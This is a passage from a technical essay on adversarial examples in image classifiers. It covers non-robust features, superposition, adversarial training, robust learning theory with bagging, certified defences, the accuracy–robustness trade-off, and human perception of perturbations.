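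This helps to explain how a violation of the iid assumption can be "tiny", in Schölkopf's word, and still cause so many errors. The total variation distance between the original and the attacked data is only 0.024 for a single feature and its label, but it is 0.997, almost the maximum, for the whole input and its label. At that distance, the total variation bound allows the error rate to rise from 0.1% to 99.9%, which is what happens. The small changes to individual features add up to a very large change in the distribution, so the guarantee has not failed under a small change in distribution.

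The Wasserstein distance stays small, at most 0.06 when measured by the largest change in any feature. But the sum can change by 10,000 times that distance, so the Wasserstein bound is no more reassuring.

The example is unrealistic in one respect. Someone who saw only these 10,000 features would also have to conclude that the attacked input belongs to the other class. In a photograph, people can still recognize the object because the attack leaves its visible shape alone. To imitate this, we can add a feature z that equals y 95% of the time and that small changes cannot flip. The optimal rule then predicts the sign of

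0.06 · (sum of the 10,000 features) + 2.94 · z

The first term is typically 18y, so the second rarely affects the result.

| Rule | Unchanged inputs | Random changes of 0.06 | Changes of 0.06 against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 99.87% | 99.86% | 0.13% |
| Optimal combination with z | 99.95% | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| z alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |

On unchanged inputs, the optimal combination makes about a hundredth as many errors as z alone. ERM compares only the error rates on unchanged inputs, so more data from P makes it more likely to choose a fragile rule. The digit reader failed in a similar way by relying on the colour of the forms, but that colour stopped predicting the label when the office changed, whereas the weak features here keep predicting it until somebody interferes with them.

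To measure this weakness, we replace each input with the worst one in an allowed set Δ of changes:

R_rob(f) = E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], with (x, y) from P

With the 0-1 loss, the robust risk is the probability that at least one allowed change leads to an error. If Δ allows every weak feature to change by up to 0.06, the robust risk is 99.4% for the optimal combination and 5% for z alone. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the robust risk with the probability that a randomly chosen allowed change leads to an error. For a given input, that probability can be close to zero even when the worst-case loss is 1.

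### Rare errors can be close to almost every input

In high dimensions, a typical input can be close to an error even when the rule is right 99.87% of the time. Take the class y = +1, without the extra feature z. The rule misclassifies an input from this class if its sum is negative. The straight-line distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest error is its sum divided by 100, or about 3 for a typical input. Two random inputs from this class are about 141 apart, so a typical input is almost fifty times closer to the nearest error than to another typical input.

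A perturbation with Euclidean norm 3 would be large if it changed only one feature, since each feature has a standard deviation of 1. Spread evenly over 10,000 features, it changes each by only 0.03.

Suppose that the inputs of a class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and that the classifier gets a fraction r of them wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the inputs are then within a distance Φ⁻¹(1 − r) of an error, however the errors are arranged, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This distance is 2.3 for an error rate of 1%, 3 for 0.13%, and 6 for one in a billion, so doubling it from 3 to 6 requires reducing the error rate by a factor of more than a million.

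*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a similar problem with trained networks. The inputs were points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and the network had to predict which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, which kept the correct label the same. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

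They also proved that if a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Sixty networks of three designs came close to this limit whenever the researchers could measure the networks' error rates. Each network was about as robust as any classifier with its error rate could be, so making it more robust would have required reducing its errors.

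One of these designs, the quadratic network, shows how so few errors can go with a badly wrong rule. Its boundary between the classes is

Σ αᵢ zᵢ² = 1

where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network makes no errors if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, more than 300 coefficients ended up outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. A random input gives roughly equal weight to all the coefficients, so those that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. An attacker can shift the input towards the coordinates whose coefficients are wrong in the same direction.

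Gilmer and colleagues then started the quadratic network with parameters that produced no errors and continued training it to minimize the average loss. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

High dimension makes adversarial examples hard to avoid if the model still makes any errors. They are not inevitable, because the same network reached a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data and an ordinary starting point.

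The argument is weaker for real images, which vary much more in some directions than in others. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors with a probability of 1% whose average distance from the digits was 6.59. The errors of an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% were only 1.3 away on average, so geometry alone does not force them to be that close. Another artificial set, in a direction in which digits hardly vary, had a probability of only 0.01% but an average distance of 0.084. We still need to explain why training makes networks so sensitive to small changes in some directions.

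### Are networks too linear?

At first, researchers suspected that deep networks were too irregular or had overfitted. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too linear. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixels, and the average size of its weights is m. If we change each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by

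ε · m · n

No pixel has changed by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of pixels, as it did with the 10,000 features. Engineers design networks to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train, so Goodfellow and colleagues expected the same calculation to work for networks. It leads to an attack that needs only one gradient, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

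Here ∇ₓ ℓ says how the training loss changes with each pixel.

| Data and model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

People can see a change of 0.25 per pixel in an image of a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues defend using a change this large because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. In their demonstration on an ImageNet photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change the network's prediction.

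The success of the fast gradient sign method shows that a linear approximation is good enough to find many errors, but it does not prove that linearity causes them. Many networks are piecewise linear, so *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linearity assumption by counting the linear pieces along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did.

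The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. It does refute the strict version, in which the network is a single linear function around each image. But neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope, so counting them does not measure how far the network's output departs from a straight line.

The spheres are a clearer counterexample, because the quadratic network had adversarial examples even though it has no linear decision boundary. Near-linearity is enough to make a model vulnerable, as the linear classifier on MNIST shows, but it isn't necessary. The linear explanation also doesn't account for why a model would give weight to so many fragile features.

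### Features that predict well but break easily

In the 10,000-feature example, the weak features get their weight because they predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the same is true of image classifiers. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y = ±1, its usefulness is

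E[ y · f(x) ]

and its usefulness under attack is

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

A useful feature is non-robust if an attack removes or reverses its relation to the label. In the example, the usefulness of the rescaled sum of the weak features falls from 0.95 to −0.95 when the attacker moves every feature by 0.06. The sturdy feature z has a usefulness of 0.90 with or without the attack. ERM selects the sum because it considers only usefulness without the attack.

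To find out whether real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the following experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a new class at random.
3. They changed the image slightly so that the network would assign it to the new class.
4. They labelled the changed image with the new class, so that a picture that clearly showed a dog might now have the label "cat".
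5. They trained a second network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. They tested the second network on the original test images, with their correct labels.

To a person, the labels in the new training set look random. The second network was still right 63.3% of the time. If the perturbations were meaningless, it would have had little to learn and would have been right about 10% of the time.

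In another version, every class always had the same replacement label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats, for example. Visible shape then predicted the new label in training, and a network that relied on shape would call every real dog a cat and get every test image wrong. The second network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
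|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed replacement for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. All figures are accuracies on unchanged test images.)

The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the correct class in ordinary photographs. The iid guarantee works as intended for these patterns, since using them lowers the risk under P. In a mathematical example from Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier fitted to two normal distributions measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction. If the data vary little in some direction, a change in that direction that looks small to people is large by this measure. That fits the artificial error set on MNIST that was only 0.084 away from typical digits.

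They also ran the experiment in the opposite direction. From a network that other training methods had made robust, they built a set of images that preserved mainly the features this network used. Ordinary ERM on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so vulnerability must depend partly on the data.

The theory also offers an explanation for transfer. If two networks learn the same fragile features, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

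Other researchers soon questioned how much the experiment proves. Gabriel Goh pointed out that in the random version, the perturbations might also create a slight relation between visible features and the new labels, and he found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. This relation cannot explain the accuracy in the version with fixed replacements, where the visible features lead to wrong answers on the test images.

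Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a second network cannot learn to classify ordinary images by training on them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and that non-robust features need not be the only cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that many adversarial perturbations use predictive patterns, but it does not show that all do.

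### More features than dimensions

The relabelling experiment and the definition of a non-robust feature leave open how a network stores such features. One proposal is that a layer represents more features than it has units. A layer with n units has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. It usually does little harm, because only a few features are active at a time and the network can learn to ignore weak signals.

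An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If feature i overlaps with a target feature by εᵢ and the attacker raises it by δᵢ, the target rises by

Σ δᵢ εᵢ

Each term may be negligible while the sum is large, which is again the arithmetic of the 10,000 features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarely active, so they could control superposition by changing how often the features occurred. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they also trained networks on attacked inputs, superposition fell.

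Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in large networks or change it at will. Gorton and Lewis therefore studied ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct internal signals from a few learned features. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust versions of ResNet-18, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

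This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not change superposition in ResNet-18. Instead, they changed robustness and measured a proxy for superposition. They acknowledge that they cannot say how much superposition contributes. It cannot be the only cause, because a linear classifier on raw pixels, which has no hidden layer in which to store features, had an error rate of 99.9% on images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method.

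Superposition and non-robust features may be parts of the same explanation. In the follow-up *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi, an independent researcher, suggests that training on attacked inputs makes a network discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. He used the same small networks with 70 weak features and 30 strong ones, which had 30 times the amplitude. After training on attacked inputs, the networks had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. With ordinary training, they kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

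The experiment's design makes this result less surprising. Elimadi defined the non-robust features by their low amplitude, and the attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length. With his settings, that is several times the largest value any non-robust feature can take, so the attack can mask any of them. The network does almost as well when it ignores these features. The experiment shows that the two explanations are compatible in a small model, but not whether large image classifiers behave the same way.

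### Adversarial examples inside the training distribution

An input can be adversarial without being unlike the training data. The errors on the spheres were points that could have occurred in training, since the search was restricted to the sphere. Adding a precisely calculated pattern to a photograph, however, probably does produce an image that no camera would record.

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for such errors in pictures of objects. They rendered about half a million images of 3D models in 11 categories, choosing the camera position and lighting at random from fixed ranges, so they knew the training distribution exactly. They then took new images that a network classified correctly and made small changes to the camera or the lights, always within the training ranges, to look for a misclassified view.

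| Network | Accuracy on random views | Searches over the camera that found an error | Average change in the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 1.3% |

(The last column gives the change as a share of the range of camera settings.)

These networks were not very accurate even without a search for errors. ResNet-18 misclassified a quarter of all random views, so it is less surprising that a search often finds a misclassified view nearby. In the table, the search also succeeded less often against more accurate networks. Madan and colleagues found similar errors for ImageNet photographs by generating slightly different views of them, but they could not be sure that the new views belonged to the training distribution.

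Their simpler experiment avoids the problem of low accuracy. Every feature was a random number between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other. Any single feature is enough to tell the classes apart, and the networks were more than 99% accurate. Yet unless the training set was extremely large, a search that stayed within the range of the original class found an error from nearly every starting point. One network for 20 features was robust mostly because of its random initial weights, which is another case of underspecification. Searches succeeded at most 22% of the time when the researchers repeated the training or drew new data, but 99% of the time when they changed the initial weights.

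Madan and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on theories that attribute adversarial examples to a difference between training and test distributions. The results do show that an individual adversarial example can come from within the training distribution. The risk under P in the iid guarantee already includes such errors, but they contribute little to it because they are rare.

An attacker who searches for these errors and submits only them still changes the distribution. On the spheres, the misclassified points are so rare that 20 million random draws included none, but under the attacker's distribution Q they can make up nearly all the inputs. The total variation distance between P and Q is then close to 1, even though every input from Q could also have come from P. A filter that rejects only inputs that could not have come from the training distribution would accept every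 input from Q.

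## Can a model be trained against the worst perturbation instead?

ERM picks up fragile features because it counts errors only on unchanged inputs. To avoid this, we can minimize the robust risk instead. Its empirical version averages the loss over the training set after the worst change δ from the allowed set Δ to each input:

R̂_rob(f) = (1/n) Σ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Robust ERM chooses a predictor that minimizes this average. In the example with 10,000 weak features, it would, with enough data, choose the sturdy feature z alone over the fragile combination that ERM chooses.

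Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it. Aleksander Madry and colleagues described the standard method, adversarial training, in 2017. It alternates between two steps for every batch of training examples:

1. Search: hold the weights fixed and change each input to raise its loss. The search takes several small steps of the fast gradient sign method and, after each one, moves any pixel that has changed by more than the permitted amount back to the limit.
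2. Update: hold the changed inputs fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, as in ordinary training.

With three search steps, a batch needs four gradient computations instead of one.

This method still relies on the iid assumption. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, stress that the learner gets an ordinary iid sample and that the attacker acts only at test time. The original inputs must come independently from P, and the attacker may then move each one within Δ. For any test distribution Q produced by such moves, R_Q(f) ≤ R_rob(f). The bound does not cover an attacker who also chooses which inputs to send or who makes a change outside Δ.

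For a single model fixed in advance, the iid theory carries over to the worst-case loss. That loss lies between 0 and 1 on each example, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin of 1.4 points for 10,000 test images, provided we can compute the loss. The union bound also works as before for a finite class, but infinite classes cause difficulties.

### A class that robust ERM cannot learn

For ordinary errors, a finite VC dimension guarantees that ERM learns, but Montasser and colleagues constructed a class with VC dimension at most 1 for which robust ERM fails.

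In one example, 300 inputs all have the label +1 and are far enough apart that their allowed neighbourhoods do not overlap. Every predictor in the class answers +1 on all 300 inputs, but each has 100 vulnerable inputs, meaning it answers −1 at one point in each of their neighbourhoods. The class contains one predictor for every choice of 100 vulnerable inputs, and no two predictors answer −1 at the same point.

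The class has VC dimension at most 1 because it cannot label any two points in all four ways. Doing so would require a predictor that answers −1 at both points, but that predictor would be the only one to answer −1 at either, so no predictor could answer −1 at just one of them. Yet the class can produce robust errors on any chosen 100 of the 300 inputs, so its robust errors can form very many different patterns.

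Suppose that P is uniform over 200 of the inputs and that the learner does not know which. One predictor has the other 100 as its vulnerable inputs, so its robust risk is zero. From 100 training examples, robust ERM finds a predictor that is not vulnerable on any training input, so its empirical robust risk is zero. But this predictor must be vulnerable on 100 of the unseen inputs, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which of those occur under P. On average at least 50 of them do, so for at least one such P the expected robust risk is at least 50/200, or 25%, even though the ordinary risk is always zero. The same argument applies to every proper learner, which must return a member of the class.

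More examples would solve this particular problem. But Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for all sample sizes into a single class whose VC dimension is still at most 1. For that class, no number of examples is enough for every P.

The learner can succeed by choosing a predictor outside the class, such as the one that outputs +1 everywhere, which has no robust errors. For ordinary errors, requiring the learner to choose from within the class (proper learning) worsens the guarantee by only a modest factor, but here proper learning fails completely.

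These predictors, with their isolated errors, do not resemble practical classifiers. Montasser and colleagues say it is an open question whether any neural network class of interest has the same problem.

### Voting among robust predictors

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class with a finite VC dimension and every Δ. It runs robust ERM on many small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting predictors by majority vote. To cause an error, a single perturbation must make at least half of the predictors wrong. In the construction above, no two predictors are wrong on the same input, so a majority vote of any three different predictors has no robust errors.

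The original guarantee required many examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, their number grew with d · d*, where d is the VC dimension and d* is the dual VC dimension. The dual dimension swaps the roles of inputs and predictors. It is the largest number of predictors whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. It is about as large as d for linear classifiers, but for some classes it reaches 2^(d+1) − 1. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, concluded that robust learning had to go beyond ERM and uniform convergence.

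Two papers removed the exponential sample requirement in 2026, and both use robust ERM. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains robust ERM on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote, an old method called bagging. If the class contains a perfectly robust predictor, the vote's robust risk falls in proportion to d/n. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the same rate with a different kind of bagging and extended the result to classes without a perfectly robust predictor. For those classes, robust learning needs on the order of d/ε² examples to reach an excess robust risk of ε, the same as ordinary learning.

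For the perfectly robust case, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner runs robust ERM on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the training set and takes a majority vote. In their proof, they leave out each example in turn. Suppose that q of the omitted examples each have an allowed change that makes the majority vote of the predictors trained without that example wrong. For each of these q examples, let zᵢ be one such changed input.

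- At least half of the subsets without example i yield a predictor that is wrong on zᵢ. That is at least a quarter of all subsets.
- By averaging, at least one subset in sixteen yields a predictor that is wrong on q/5 or more of the zᵢ.
- A predictor trained on example i is right on zᵢ, because robust ERM made it right on every allowed change to that example. A predictor that is wrong on a given q/5 of the zᵢ can therefore come only from subsets that omit all of those examples, at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the total.
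- By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on the q points, if q is at least d.

Together these give

1/16 ≤ (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5)

which is impossible once q reaches 60d. At most 60d of the omitted examples are therefore robust errors. For d = 10 and 10,000 examples, that is an expected robust risk of at most 6%. The ordinary VC dimension is enough here because the zᵢ are fixed points, so the proof never has to count patterns of robust errors.

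No computer could train on all the subsets. Montasser needs only about d* resamples, but he proves that some classes require about that many. For these classes, a learner that calls robust ERM at most d* − 1 times can have a robust risk above 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples it has. For ordinary errors, a vote among three ERM classifiers is enough. Both papers assume that robust ERM finds the true minimum, which adversarial training does not guarantee. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave the design of better training methods for networks to future work.

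### When robust learning needs more data

Even with a worst-case guarantee, learning to withstand perturbations can require more training data than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave an example in 2018 with two classes, each normally distributed around its own mean.

Suppose each input has 10,000 features. Feature j has mean yθⱼ and standard deviation 5, where each θⱼ is either +1 or −1 and is unknown to the learner. A simple learner estimates each θⱼ by averaging yᵢxᵢⱼ over the training examples, uses the estimates as weights, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. The attacker may change every feature by 0.5. For a typical training set, the accuracies are as follows.

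| Training examples | Unchanged inputs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | about 8% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | about 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

A model trained on one example has weights that are mostly noise. On unchanged inputs, the noise in different weights cancels out. An attacker who knows the weights can change each part of the input to work against its weight, so the effects of the noise add up.

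The gap widens with the number of features. With a million features and a standard deviation of 15.8, one example still gives over 99.9% accuracy on unchanged inputs, but the number needed for 50% accuracy under attack rises from about 5 to about 48. Montasser and colleagues report a theorem that every learner needs at least on the order of √k / log k examples for robust learning with k features, while a constant number is enough for ordinary learning.

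This is compatible with the results on bagging. Linear classifiers on k features have a VC dimension of about k, so the worst-case guarantee requires examples in proportion to k, with or without an attacker. Schmidt's two classes are unusually easy for ordinary learning and less easy for robust learning. The additional data need not be labelled. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove in *Robust Alignment* (2026) that on the order of √k unlabelled inputs close the gap in this example.

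Adversarially trained networks also have a large gap between robust error on the training data and on new data. Leslie Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that this gap can grow during training. After a certain point, further adversarial training kept lowering robust loss on the training set while robust accuracy on the test set got worse. They called this robust overfitting. Stopping training early matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods others had recently proposed.

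### What the most robust models achieve

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that measures the robust accuracy of image classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original publications had claimed for almost all the defences. These figures are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails. The leaderboard therefore invites outsiders to submit results from attacks designed for a particular model.

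*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model in each category and, in the last column, how much clean accuracy robust models lose on average compared with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture.

| Data and allowed change | Models | Best model, clean | Best model, attacked | Average loss of clean accuracy |
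|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

A change of 8/255 is eight brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. Even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies at least a quarter of the images under an attack of this size.

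Bunzel's main comparison is between robust models and the best ordinary model of any design, with average accuracy losses of 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 (with the per-pixel limit) and 17.9 on ImageNet. These figures combine the accuracy lost to robustness with the benefits of larger networks and more training data. Matching architectures is fairer, but Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the 186 models, and the ordinary accuracies come from published sources with different training recipes. The figures in the last column could be too low because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the first row used extra training data, and for ImageNet he took ordinary accuracies from an older training recipe although a better one was available.

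The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may understate what is possible in 2026.

### Guarantees that do not depend on an attack

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that withstood earlier attacks. Certified methods avoid this by proving that no allowed change can alter a prediction. One such method, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier f. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs f on each copy, and outputs the most frequent label. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues derived its exact guarantee in 2019.

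Suppose that f gives the label "dog" to a share p of all noisy copies of an image. If somebody changes the image by a vector of length r, the share is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

with Φ as before. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change, because no other region with the same probability p loses as much when the noise moves. The label cannot change while this share is above one half, that is, as long as

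r < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58.

The method has to estimate p by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies it is 3.8σ, but the classifier has to run 100,000 times per image. The classifier must also recognize noisy images, so a larger σ increases the radius but lowers accuracy on clean images.

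Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for all changes of length up to 0.5. This is much smaller than the change in the RobustBench table. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing all of them by 4/255 gives a vector of length 6.1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by about a third of one brightness level. Other certified methods calculate limits on a network's output layer by layer. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that provable defences have had great difficulty with large networks and with datasets the size of ImageNet.

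A certificate shows that a prediction stays the same under every allowed perturbation, but the prediction may still be wrong. On labelled test images, the share of predictions that are both right and certified gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, and the share that stay right under an attack gives an upper limit. If the test images are an iid sample from P, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the lower limit, minus a margin for sampling error, also holds with high probability for new images from P.

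### Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

In the example with the weak features, the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose that an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. An input with the label +1 and z = +1 then has weak features with mean −0.03, so it is indistinguishable from an unchanged input with the label −1 for which z is wrong. A predictor that classifies the first input correctly must therefore misclassify the second. Since z is right 95% of the time, or 19 times as often as it is wrong, a robust accuracy of A requires a clean error rate of at least A/19. A robust accuracy of 95% thus requires a clean error rate of at least 5%, regardless of the amount of training data. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an example of the same form in 2019, and Bunzel cites their analysis as showing that the trade-off is inherent.

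The argument requires the fragile features to contain information about the label that the sturdy ones lack. This may not be true of photographs, since people recognize most objects without noticing changes of a few brightness levels. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that any two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than twice the allowed change of 8/255, so the neighbourhoods of images with different labels do not overlap. Some function is therefore both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on these images. A learner may still fail to find a function that also works on new images, and the shortage of data in Schmidt's example may be a better model of that difficulty.

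Wang and colleagues found evidence that the training method causes part of the loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the boundary images, which the network classified correctly but got wrong under an attack with a tenth of the usual strength. Weakening the perturbations on these images during training hardly affected robustness, and at the right strength it improved clean accuracy. Weakening them on all the other images made the network much less robust. Their full method reportedly improves on 14 earlier ones in both clean and robust accuracy, although the tests used small images and modestly sized networks.

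These positions are largely compatible. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a distribution can force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, while Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 doesn't force one on its training images. The remaining accuracy loss in the RobustBench table must then come from limited data, the choice of network or the training method, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. I expect some of it to disappear with better training, as some has since 2019.

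### When the correct label changes too

The definition of robust risk assumes that every input in the allowed neighbourhood has the same correct label. If a small change turns a 7 into a 1, a classifier that answers 1 is counted as wrong. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens in practice. They made small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers, and robust models, including certified ones, kept their original answer. The certificate guaranteed an error on those images because it guaranteed that the answer would stay the same. Training the models to ignore changes that don't affect the class had made them more likely to miss changes that do.

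A smaller neighbourhood reduces this problem but also protects against fewer attacks. No single distance is right for all images, because a change that is invisible in one place may, in another, remove the only stroke that separates two digits. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) makes the related objection that the standard theory fixes one type of perturbation in advance, although realistically no one can know which type will occur.

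Robust training puts no direct constraint on the classifier outside the neighbourhoods. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers there, using an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, such as one that the first called a lion and the second a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

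| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on pictures made to divide them from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, average | 67.3% |
| Another person, average | 81.3% |

The first row is less striking than it looks, because the four classifiers' average had to be 50%. The two classifiers being compared always chose different labels and each person chose one of the two, so every answer matched exactly one classifier. The experiment could have found that one classifier did much better than the others, but it did not. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that shared people's category boundaries scored about 86%, even on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

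The third row does not have this limitation, because none of the 17 classifiers was used to make the pictures. The classifiers agreed with people 14 points less often than people agreed with each other. Their agreement with people did not correlate significantly with their robust accuracy, although 17 models are too few to detect a weak relationship.

Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary classifiers, so their results do not show that robust training reduces agreement with people. They cite an earlier study with simpler images, in which people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

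## Can anyone tell that the data have shifted?

The guarantees for shifted or perturbed data depend on how far Q is from P, so relying on them requires noticing when that distance grows. People can see some changes, and statistical tests can detect others without labels, but people and tests can both miss a change that greatly raises the error rate.

### What people notice

Researchers often call adversarial perturbations "imperceptible". The term could mean that people do not notice the change, that it does not affect their judgement, or that they still give the image its original label.

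In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to pick out altered photographs of birds. Each person saw ten birds in five versions: the original, and copies with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels per pixel. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted changes of 4 levels more than half the time and changes of 8 levels over 80% of the time.

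Eight levels is also the limit in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 test, so that test may include changes that an attentive person can see. However, the participants had seen examples and knew what to look for, and the bird photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10 images. A per-pixel limit is a crude measure of visibility. The behavioural study *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that neither this limit nor several alternatives matched what people perceive as a small change.

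*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether perturbations influence people who see an image only briefly. The researchers altered photographs so that ten networks would confuse two classes, such as cats and dogs. The perturbations, at 32 levels, were large enough to see. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by noise patterns, and then chose between the two classes. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but removed nearly all of its effect on networks.

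Most participants made more mistakes with the adversarial version than with the control, including 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs. When the picture showed something else, such as an aeroplane, people also chose the class that the perturbation favoured more often than expected by chance.

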